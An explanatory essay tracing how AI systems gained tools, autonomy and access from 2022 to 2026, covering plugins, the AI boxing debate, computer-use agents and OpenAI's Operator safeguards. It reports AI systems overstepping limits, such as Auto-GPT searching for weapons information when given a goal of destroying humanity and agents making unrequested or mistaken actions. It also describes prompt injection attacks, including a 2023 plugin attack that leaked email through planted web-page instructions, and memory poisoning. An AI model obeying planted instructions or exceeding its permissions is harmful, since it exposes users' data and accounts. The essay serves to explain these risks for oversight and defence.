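# How AI Systems Gained Autonomy and Access, 2022 to 2026

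## What are autonomy and integration in an AI system?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. To do anything else, such as search the web or pay an invoice, it depends on other software that people have attached to it. Autonomy is how far people have set up a system to act without their involvement. Integration means connecting a model to the data, accounts and software that a person or organisation relies on. Both rose a great deal between late 2022 and late 2026, and either is easy to mistake for improvement in the models themselves.

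In November 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot, ChatGPT, as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). In one of the sample conversations it published, a programmer asks why some code won't work. ChatGPT asks for more context, then suggests adding a line to close a channel, although the code already contains one. The programmer had to paste in the fix, run the program and see whether it worked. Nothing ChatGPT wrote had any effect until a person acted on it, which is roughly the arrangement that older writing on AI risk called boxing.

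OpenAI's announcement also had a section headed "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages to learn from their use. The company asked users to report harmful outputs, which were all they could report because the system could not take actions.

### How text becomes action

Four months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the chatbot's first tools, stated that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text." An instruction in that text takes effect only if another process carries it out.

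This happens through a tool call, a structured request from a model that other software carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives a weather example. The developer sends the model a user's question along with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. Suppose one tool is called get_weather and takes a location. When the user asks about Paris, the model first writes a short machine-readable request to call get_weather with the location Paris. The developer's program reads the request, looks up the weather and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then tells the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

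"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. There is always a program between the model's request and its effect, and that program can refuse the request, hold it until a person agrees, or carry it out. Permission prompts, which ask a person to approve one specific action, apply at this stage, as do spending limits and lists of blocked websites.

An agent is an AI model that repeats this exchange, using tools over several steps to reach a goal. In the loop Anthropic describes, the developer's program runs tools and returns the results for as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. The loop usually ends when the model writes a final answer. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, up to a cap on the number of rounds, so one request can set off several searches before the developer's program receives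 anything.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and its choice of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real usage, used a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. ChatGPT with a plugin was arguably an agent by that definition in the spring of 2023, but hardly one by OpenAI's. Some disagreements about when agents arrived therefore come from using different definitions.

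Tools also brought a new risk, because the result of a tool call enters the model's input as text, next to the user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, file or message, and an agent that reads it mistakes it for instructions. Before OpenAI launched plugins, its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and get round safety restrictions. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that reading the open web exposes an agent to planted instructions, but the agent can act on them only if it has tools that let it take actions. Tools can also make ordinary mistakes more serious. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Thinker to Society* how an error that would once have been misinformation can become an irreversible act, such as an unauthorised transfer of money.

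### Four things that move separately

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers intend it to operate without user involvement. Capability is how well a model performs a task when nothing restricts it, and the paper argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. For example, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy.

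A system's tools and credentials determine its action space, the set of things it can do in the world. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. The chatbot can reach the files through a dedicated Drive tool if the user switches it on, through a browser tool if it has the user's login, or through a code tool if it has the right access keys. Without one of these, it can't reach the files, however capable the model is.

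Integration is harder to define, because a new connection usually widens the action space as well. The closest treatment is *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It sets aside a model's inner abilities and focuses on where and for what the model is used, how it can affect the world, and what it is authorised to do. Stix and colleagues chose these factors partly because researchers still understand little about which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control, whereas an organisation can already decide, for example, what its payroll system will accept from an AI model.

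Any of the four can increase while the others stay the same. For example, capability alone increases when a developer switches to a better model without changing any settings.

A user can increase an AI system's autonomy by changing one setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure passed 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Better models alone should have produced jumps at each release, but the growth was smooth, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that users' trust and habits contributed. The product was also improving during this period, the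 median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January.

An agent can be highly autonomous with a small action space. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running all day in the background with nobody watching. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

Developers can enlarge just the action space by adding a tool. This became much easier after November 2024, when Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Stein catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools and sorted them by whether they read, reason or act. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads may reflect what developers were trying out more than what businesses ran every day, but the increase is clear,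 and Stein attributes it mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

An AI system can become more integrated without any change to the system itself. For example, a company might let an agent read and edit the files in one folder, which at first holds only samples. If the company later moves its live customer records there and relies on the results for its daily work, a mistake would do far more harm, even though the model, settings, tools and password are the same. In practice, companies tend to add connections one at a time. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes how individually authorised grants of access can add up to a total that nobody explicitly approved.

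A deeply integrated system can also have very little power to act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the oil company ExxonMobil that draws on operational databases, sensor readings and equipment drawings to help engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. The system makes recommendations, but the engineers make every consequential decision because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

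### One request, five systems

Suppose someone types "arrange my trip to Denver".

The chat assistant of November 2022 could write a plausible travel itinerary from its training data, but it couldn't look up current fares. A few months later, Yuvaraj (2023) noted in *Expedia collaborates with OpenAI to create ChatGPT travel plugin* that it could suggest places to stay but couldn't help users book them. The traveller had to check that the hotel existed, compare prices, book, pay and put the dates in a calendar.

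In the spring of 2023, a plugin let the assistant search Expedia for actual flights and rooms. The traveller still had to switch the plugin on and choose among the results. Hospitality Today's *Expedia, Kayak first in travel with plugins for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the traveller also had to click through to Expedia to book. OpenAI's own browsing tool could not book a trip either, because OpenAI restricted it to retrieving pages, which ruled out submitting forms.

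A computer-use agent can fill in the form. It operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so the airline's website needs no special connection. The traveller only has to sign in, watch the screen and approve the purchase. Feng and colleagues class Operator, OpenAI's early computer-use agent, among systems whose user is still a collaborator and can take over the work at any time.

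A background agent works while its user is away and reports back later. If it also has persistent memory, meaning that it keeps information from one session and uses it in later ones, it starts with a record of the traveller's hotel from last year and preference for an aisle seat. The traveller sets the dates and a budget, and the agent can then watch fares overnight. The traveller reads the report and accepts or rejects the plan, but nobody watches the individual steps any more. Memory also adds a hazard. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can poison what an agent stores, and a false note about a booking site could then spoil the next trip as well as this one.

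At the last stage the agent belongs to the traveller's employer. It finds the client meeting in the company calendar, checks the travel policy, books the trip, pays from a company account and files the expense. The traveller may only have to catch the plane, but a manager or administrator has to set the spending limit, decide which records the agent may open, and audit what it did. Those choices are easy to get wrong. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) examines a company agent that uses the employer's credentials, and finds that users may be able to get material through the agent that they have no right to open themselves. For example, an employee who can't see a director's calendar might ask the agent where the director is going.

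The plugin mostly let the system look up more information, and computer use expanded the actions it could take. Background work raised its autonomy, and the company account raised integration most of all. Models also kept improving throughout, which is a large part of why people conflate the four.

### The main steps by date

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which can only produce text.
- March 2023: OpenAI starts giving ChatGPT plugins, a read-only browser and an isolated space for running code.
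- June 2023: OpenAI opens tool calls to outside developers as "function calling".
- October 2024: Anthropic releases computer use as a public test.
- November 2024: Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol.
- January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.
- February 2025: Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code.
- April 2025: ChatGPT begins to draw on all of a user's past conversations.
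- May 2025: OpenAI releases Codex, a coding agent that works in the cloud while the user does something else.
- July 2025: The US Defense Department announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after one with OpenAI.
- August 2025: The US government's purchasing agency arranges $1 deals for federal agencies to use ChatGPT and Claude.
- January 2026: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and accounts, spreads quickly.
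- July 2026: Zheng and colleagues describe agents at work on ExxonMobil's drilling data and field records.

### Four tests for a threshold

A threshold is a point, defined in advance, at which someone must deliberately decide whether to proceed or stop. A launch post with a paragraph on safety doesn't make a release into one. A step on the list counts as "debated as a threshold" if it passes four tests:

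1. Somebody named it as a line before anyone crossed it.
2. Someone with the power to stop it made an explicit decision.
3. People contested that decision in public.
4. The decision came with conditions that could have failed.

The last test is the easiest to fudge. A slow rollout is often a sensible safeguard, but it counts as a condition only if some result would have stopped it. Iterative deployment also makes the first test hard to apply, because a company that learns by releasing takes many small steps, and none of them may look like crossing a line.

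The four tests measure whether people decided to take a step, not whether they decided well, so a step can fail all four and still have been a good idea. Hardly anyone would want a public inquiry into adding a calculator tool, for example.

ExxonMobil's example shows that a company can meet most of these tests. Another of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and Zheng and colleagues judge it technically able to do the whole job unsupervised. The company had defined levels of permitted autonomy and put this system one level below what it could manage. A person approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The system did not meet the further conditions for running unsupervised. This account comes from the company's own staff and covers two applications. According to it, the decision passes every test except public contest, which would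 hardly be expected for an internal data tool.

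## Did connecting ChatGPT to the internet end the idea of AI boxing?

AI boxing means isolating an AI system from the outside world, so that it can act only through what people choose to do with its output. People who worried about AI were debating it two decades before ChatGPT. They mostly argued about whether boxing could contain a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, kept hearing that humans could just refuse to let such a system out. He offered to play the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours, against an opponent who was sure they could refuse. The opponent could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. He won the first two games. By his own account, he then played three more for higher stakes, winning one and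 losing two. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded his opponents. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they made it harder to assume that a human gatekeeper could reliably keep an AI contained.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and ways to control it, from physical isolation to shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because people read its answers and act on them.

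Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, expected owners to open even a perfectly secure box themselves, because keeping it shut would put them too far behind competitors. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that an AI that only advises people will lose out to one that acts. Having a person approve every step is slow, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage. Acting also makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose what to look up or try next.

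### WebGPT and the burden of proof

OpenAI gave a language model live access to the web a year before it released ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, that looked things up in a text-only browser before answering. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and its progress. It replied with one command from a short list that let it search Microsoft's Bing, click a link, scroll, find a phrase, save a quotation, go back or stop. It then received a new summary, which was its only record of the earlier steps.

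Access to the browser was useful. The team trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, then improved its answers using people's preferences between pairs of answers. Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The paper also warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training might reward the trick if the model stumbled on it. Nakano and colleagues considered the actual risk very low because the model could only send searches and follow existing links, and GPT-3 seemed far too weak to exploit that access. But they wrote that the "burden of proof of safety" for web access should rise as models became more capable, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploited its access. OpenAI added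 in its announcement that following links could have side effects, and that it was working on internal safeguards.

This came fairly close to a threshold, but the standard rose with a model's capability. Nobody specified how capable a model had to be before the standard rose, or what would count as meeting it.

A small debate followed on AI risk forums. One person asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box, and was told that the question hardly applied because GPT-3 wasn't a general intelligence. A more serious critic agreed that GPT-3 was harmless but objected to the direction of the work, arguing that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would encourage a model to pursue results in an environment where its actions had permanent effects. The critic also worried that other labs might copy the approach with stronger models. This described WebGPT only partly accurately.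 The team did try reinforcement learning with the browser, but left it out of the models it mainly evaluated because it added little.

Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, addressed the worry about letting AI "out of the box" in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that as models improve, they need less access to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would help much, and those would hold back research. The critic disagreed, and thought that if even a little access is dangerous, that is a reason to restrict it more.

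A researcher who had advised the WebGPT team early on agreed with Hilton. The researcher argued that a model smart enough to be dangerous with a browser would probably be dangerous without one, and that a lab relying on the box would face catastrophe if it ever leaked. It would be better to use a slightly less intelligent model and let it do more. This argument is reasonable if labs trade intelligence for access, but in practice they kept increasing both.

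Hilton, who worked on the project, did identify one "bright line" more than a year before ChatGPT got plugins. Hilton said that training models on tasks that require real side effects in the world deserved careful thought before anyone did it.

### The plugin launch

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. It first offered them to a small group of developers and paying subscribers. Three of WebGPT's authors, including Hilton, were among the contributors. In its announcement, OpenAI cited WebGPT as an inspiration but didn't mention the bright line or explain how it had trained its models to use plugins.

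OpenAI built two of the plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. The browser searched through Bing and could send only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page. It ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems, followed websites' rules for automated visitors, and showed users which sites it had opened. The code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It could work on files the user uploaded, and it kept its work for the length of a conversation. The code could not reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

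Twelve organisations supplied the first outside plugins. Each plugin came with a short file describing its service, and ChatGPT received the file once a user switched the plugin on. Most did one fairly narrow thing, such as searching for flights or restaurant tables. Zapier, however, connects other companies' apps to one another, so its plugin could connect ChatGPT to email, spreadsheets and thousands of other services.

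OpenAI had serious reasons for connecting ChatGPT to the internet. A model with access to current information could correct some of its own errors, and users could check the sources. Plugins would act only at a user's explicit request. The company had also tested for risks in advance, and its testers' findings about prompt injection and fraudulent email contributed to its decision to roll out access gradually. But it did not publish how often the attacks worked or how well the safeguards stopped them.

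### Why a read-only browser can still do things

A browser sends a GET request to fetch whatever is at a given address, as when someone clicks an ordinary link. A POST request usually submits something, such as an order or a comment. By convention, GET requests only read data, so restricting a browser to them should prevent it from changing anything.

Nothing enforces the convention, though. If a programmer builds a "delete" button as an ordinary link, following the link deletes the file. Some ordinary browsers used to load links in advance to save time, and ended up logging people out or deleting things.

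A GET request can also carry information out, because an address can contain text that the website's owner can read. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the problem with two plugins, Zapier and one that read web pages. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that instructions planted on a page could lead ChatGPT to fetch a user's email and leak it through a request for another page. OpenAI had said that the GET restriction would reduce certain risks but not eliminate them. Rehberger's attack confirmed this, and showed that a fairly safe way of reading the web became much less safe when combined with a plugin that could open someone's inbox.

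### "You could already do this with the API"

davidad (2023), the online name of the AI researcher David Dalrymple, pointed out the mismatch the day after the launch. OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety, and had also partnered with Zapier to offer more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* objected more broadly that plugins contradicted the proposal to keep advanced AI in a box and set a precedent for stronger systems. People already knew how to talk models out of their safety training, it argued, and now a model might carry out a harmful action as well as describe it. Less careful developers could also connect their own models to the same services. The newsletter cited an unnamed OpenAI cofounder's earlier remark that POST requests would call for much more caution. The remark suggests that someone senior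 had seen a difference between reading and acting, though it wasn't a commitment.

About a week later, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier. The center wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic to do it. That is plausible, but the timing alone can't show it, because Anthropic may already have been planning the connection.

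Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was alarmed by the general trend. In *AI #5*, he called giving AI "agency and intrinsic motivation" the worst thing to be working on. He also thought OpenAI was playing down the risks of plugins. But he took seriously the main counterargument, which one person had raised by asking davidad what plugins allowed that wasn't already possible with the API.

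An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. A developer's program could use OpenAI's API to send text to a model, read the reply and do whatever the developer liked with it. Anyone who could write a little code could therefore connect the model to an email account, and OpenAI noted in its plugin announcement that many developers were already trying similar things.

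A week after the launch, a developer called Toran Bruce Richards released the best example in support of the reply, a free program called Auto-GPT that used the API and needed no plugins. Once the user gave it a goal, the program prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to make a plan and choose a command, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code. Auto-GPT carried out the command and repeated the process. By default it paused for approval each time, but users could switch that off with "continuous mode". Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Someone soon gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity, and it searched for information about weapons and posted on Twitter.

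Auto-GPT also didn't work very well. It often repeated the same steps or lost track of its goal, and people who left it running tended to end up with a large bill and few useful results. So the reply was right that developers could connect a model to almost anything, but getting the model to do something useful with the connection was much harder.

### Four ways plugins added risk anyway

Mowshowitz listed four ways in which plugins might still matter.

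In principle, plugins made connections easy for people who couldn't program and made relying on them feel normal, but they had little effect at first. In June 2023, Willison (2023) relayed a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison used browsing and the code interpreter every day, but no outside plugin had become part of his routine. Using a website directly was often quicker than using a plugin.

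Plugins also gave companies a reason to build connections, because they could reach ChatGPT's users by writing a description of a service they already had. Within days, people had discovered more than 80 unreleased plugins, and others had got plugins working with rival models, much as the Center for AI Safety had feared. OpenAI had said it expected open standards for connecting AI to applications, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol later became one.

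Mowshowitz's third worry was that people would get into bad habits. This is hard to test with evidence from 2023 because so few people used plugins then. Anthropic later found that experienced Claude Code users more often approve everything automatically, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that plugins contributed.

The fourth was training, where the reply was weakest. An outside developer had to describe each tool in the prompt and hope the model would use it properly, while OpenAI could change the model itself. Mowshowitz missed this at first and added it after Stephen Wolfram, whose company made one of the plugins, explained that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT when to use outside tools. Mowshowitz still doubted that training made a fundamental difference, since clever prompting could get a developer part of the way.

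In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers much the same advantage through function calling. It had trained new versions of its models to detect when a tool would help and to write the tool call, so developers no longer needed careful prompting to get usable commands. When OpenAI announced plugins, it had described a similar plan to let developers use them in their own applications.

Function calling also changed who was responsible for the limits. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT's browser from submitting forms, but it could not set that limit for every developer's program, so it gave advice instead. It warned developers about prompt injection through tool results and recommended asking the user before sending an email or buying something, but developers could ignore this advice.

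After June, the API reply was much closer to being true, largely because of what OpenAI had done. It was never a complete defence, because if the API had already let the model out, that was OpenAI's decision too. OpenAI had opened its API in 2020, partly on the argument that it could cut off anyone who misused it, and had begun giving developers access to GPT-4 only nine days before the plugin launch. The reply makes plugins look less like a turning point, but it only moves the question of when anyone decided to let the model out back to an earlier release.

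### What became of plugins and their limits

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through "actions", which worked much like the plugins they replaced. OpenAI shut plugins down in the spring of 2024, in large part because of weak demand, but chatbots continued to call outside services.

In July 2023 OpenAI switched off browsing because of copyright, not fears about AI escaping. The feature sometimes displayed the full text of articles that publishers charged for. OpenAI restored it in September, and by October Fortune (2023) was describing a possible future in which Google became "a plug-in or reference resource".

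Mowshowitz had wondered how long OpenAI would keep the GET-only limit, and it lasted longer than sceptics might have guessed. ChatGPT's users could get round it with other plugins from the start, but OpenAI's own web agent did not fill in forms for the public until Operator in January 2025. According to Willison, OpenAI's later coding agent still has a setting that allows only GET and two similarly harmless kinds of request. Internet access for that agent is off by default, and users who turn it on can restrict it to a list of approved sites.

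The code interpreter's isolation has weakened the least. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code running inside ChatGPT still could not make general requests to the internet. It could install software packages through channels that OpenAI controlled, and a separate tool could download certain public files. The isolation was looser than in March 2023, but OpenAI was clearly still trying to maintain it.

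### Had anyone asked for a box?

Some people blamed the critics for what had happened. In *Is law (AI lawyer) safety critical?*, a page of forum comments, Lone Pine said roughly that Yudkowsky had argued boxing wouldn't work, technologists had eventually agreed and concluded that they needn't bother, and people who worried about AI safety had then been astonished. Lone Pine thought it strange to complain that something hadn't happened when nobody had said it needed to.

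Yudkowsky's argument concerned a system much more intelligent than its keepers, so it has little bearing on whether to restrict GPT-4. A barrier that can't stop a superintelligence might still stop a weaker system, or slow it down long enough for somebody to notice. One forum participant compared this to chess, where a strong program can beat an amateur even without its queen but might lose if it also gives up both rooks. Dismissing boxing because it couldn't work forever meant giving up whatever protection it could offer in the meantime.

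But some people had argued for boxing. The critic of WebGPT had said that OpenAI should set an example by boxing its models, and Mowshowitz had called keeping AI off the internet the most basic rule of all. Others on the forums said that people broadly agreed boxing would fail eventually, but disagreed about whether it was worth doing to gain months or years. A week before the plugin launch, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy. This was an unusually direct warning from inside the company, though he didn't call for boxing.

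There was no organised demand that a company could accept or refuse. Even the open letter that appeared within days of the plugin launch, which asked labs to pause the training of more powerful models, did not address what existing models could connect to.

A campaign in 2023 might have led to a delay or tighter rules for Zapier, but it seems unlikely to have kept chatbots off the internet for long. The researcher who had advised the WebGPT team thought the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if someone had made a more convincing case that it was harmful. That suggests OpenAI was open to persuasion in 2021, when it was building a research prototype. By 2023 OpenAI had a hugely popular product whose users had been asking for plugins since its release, and a competitor that would do something similar within a week.

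### A default rather than a policy

OpenAI never kept ChatGPT in the kind of box that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had considered. Anyone who signed up could get answers from it from the first day, and programs could act on the output of OpenAI's models through the API well before that. WebGPT had used the live web during training. ChatGPT was confined to text in November 2022, but OpenAI presented that limit as the starting point of a product and did not promise to keep it.

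Connecting ChatGPT to the internet in 2023 did not end boxing as a practice, because no leading chatbot had been boxed. It did end a default. Until then, a foolish suggestion from ChatGPT ordinarily had no effect unless a person carried it out. Afterwards, OpenAI and other developers had to decide which actions to allow, and anyone who wanted to exclude an action had to justify excluding it.

This reversed the burden of proof that OpenAI's own researchers had proposed in 2021. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI did let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without help. The testers found them ineffective at this. That was decent evidence that GPT-4 was not about to escape, but much weaker evidence about a model with access to someone's inbox, where a planted web page could cause harm even if the model had no goals of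 its own. OpenAI never said what test result would have led it to leave Zapier out of the launch.

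## How did models come to operate computers and browsers?

ChatGPT could connect to a service through a plugin only if someone had built one. Much of the software people use at work has no such connection, but nearly all of it has an on-screen interface. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate software through that interface. OpenAI followed three months later, and by late 2026 the best models could do short office tasks this way with very few mistakes.

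### How the loop works

Computer use is the same exchange of tool calls and results that other agents rely on, except that the tools are a mouse and keyboard and the results are pictures. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) has a simple example, in which the user asks for the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet. The steps are roughly these:

1. The developer's program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request.
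2. The model finds cell C5 in the picture and works out its position in pixels.
3. The model writes a tool call to click at that position, 210 pixels across and 237 down.
4. The program clicks there and sends back a new screenshot.
5. The model sees the selected cell and asks the program to type 200 and press Enter.
6. After checking another screenshot, the model reports that it has finished.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explained that Claude had to learn to count pixels accurately before it could give useful mouse commands. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. For safety, the company kept the model off the internet during this training, the kind of care that Jacob Hilton had urged in the WebGPT debate.

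Claude worked from a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared between two of them. It couldn't yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped one long recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone.

Operating a screen is also a slow way to use a computer. jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026) advises using the narrowest tool that can finish the job, and the screen only when nothing else works. On Artificial Analysis's office tasks, the top models scored two or three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost, when they could write code instead of operating the screen.

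### Why a click is hard to control

Before computer use, a developer had to build or find a tool for each thing an agent should do, and the agent could do nothing else. Anthropic described computer use as making "the model fit the tools". An agent that can use a screen and has a login can file expenses in a twenty-year-old program that nobody ever connected to other software. It can do more or less whatever the account holder could do by hand.

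Computer use weakened one of the main ways of controlling an agent. If a developer provides a tool called send_email, the program that carries out tool calls can hold every email until a person approves it. With computer use, the program receives a request to click at a pair of coordinates, which might open a menu or pay an invoice. The program can still block whole websites or applications, but it has no easy way to identify the clicks that need approval. Developers have therefore relied heavily on the model to recognise important steps and ask before taking them.

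### From a developers' test to Operator

Anthropic gave computer use to developers first, and *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it experimental and encouraged them to begin with low-risk tasks. The company argued that it was better to introduce the capability while models were still fairly weak. A US election was two weeks away, so Anthropic monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

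OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a remote web browser, to a small group of users on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains why it had more safeguards than ChatGPT's read-only browser.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were worse: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

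OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask the user for confirmation before it finalised anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the 2023 plugin attack, obtained OpenAI's instructions to the model, and Willison (2025) quoted them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator had to ask before the last step of any task with "external side effects", including deleting data and making appointments, but not before adding an item to a shopping cart. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked in about 92% of the cases where it should have.

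OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks even with the user's consent, including banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions such as whether to accept a job application. It refused 94% of such tasks in testing. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Users typed in their own passwords and payment details, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* said the agent would not take screenshots while they did.

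These rules applied to OpenAI's own product, Operator. In March 2025, within seven weeks of Operator's release, the company offered the underlying model to selected developers, who could use it outside a browser and change its instructions. OpenAI kept its checks for planted instructions and sensitive sites, and supplied an isolated environment to run the model in. But it acknowledged that developers might be able to use prompts to get around the model's refusals, and it could only recommend the human oversight that it had built into Operator.

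### ChatGPT agent and its temporary limits

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to apps such as Gmail. Paying individuals and small teams got it first, companies and universities followed in August, and users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledged that its wider access and larger number of users made it riskier overall than Operator. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

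The new agent kept watch mode, the confirmations and the ban on bank transfers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, and every time before a financial transaction. It refused 89% of forbidden financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the latest version of Operator.

OpenAI added two limits because the agent could now reach so much at once. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not use the agent to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. It also restricted the terminal to GET requests for images and certain datasets, much as it had restricted ChatGPT's first browser. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "may revisit" both limits and watch mode, and in its launch post that it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. It did not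 name a test result that would justify lifting the two limits.

### Into the user's own browser and computer

Operator and ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser where the user had to sign in to each site. In late 2025, AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet put the agent inside the user's everyday browser, where it could act in accounts that were already open. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications on the computer. It paused on certain sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of all their accounts.

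In 2026 agents gained access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic let Claude operate users' own Macs in March, and OpenAI gave its coding app, Codex, a similar ability. Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* reported that Mac users would get it first, with the EU and UK to follow. By May, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), Codex could keep working on a Mac after the screen had locked. Codex asks for permission before it uses each new application, but users who choose "Always allow" won't be asked again.

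In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator stopped working on an email page if the user looked at something else. By May 2026, OpenAI's Codex could click through approved applications on a locked computer. The two are different products, so the comparison is a little unfair.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs people to a newer product, ChatGPT Work, and to a "cloud browser", which again runs separately from the user's own browser. In an early version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to visit only public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. In a later version, it described a secure way to sign in.

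MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* found that the agent asks before using each website by default. Users can let it approve sites automatically after a risk check, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. Under either setting, the agent must still get separate confirmation for consequential actions. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* still lists purchases, deletions and sharing personal information among these. This confirmation requirement, the central rule from Operator, has lasted almost two years. OpenAI mostly relaxed the rules about where an agent could work and whether anyone had to watch.

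### What OSWorld measures

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, a set of about 360 tasks on a virtual computer running Linux. The agent is told to do something, such as change a setting or edit a document, and uses real programs to do it. A script then checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's page of agent results.

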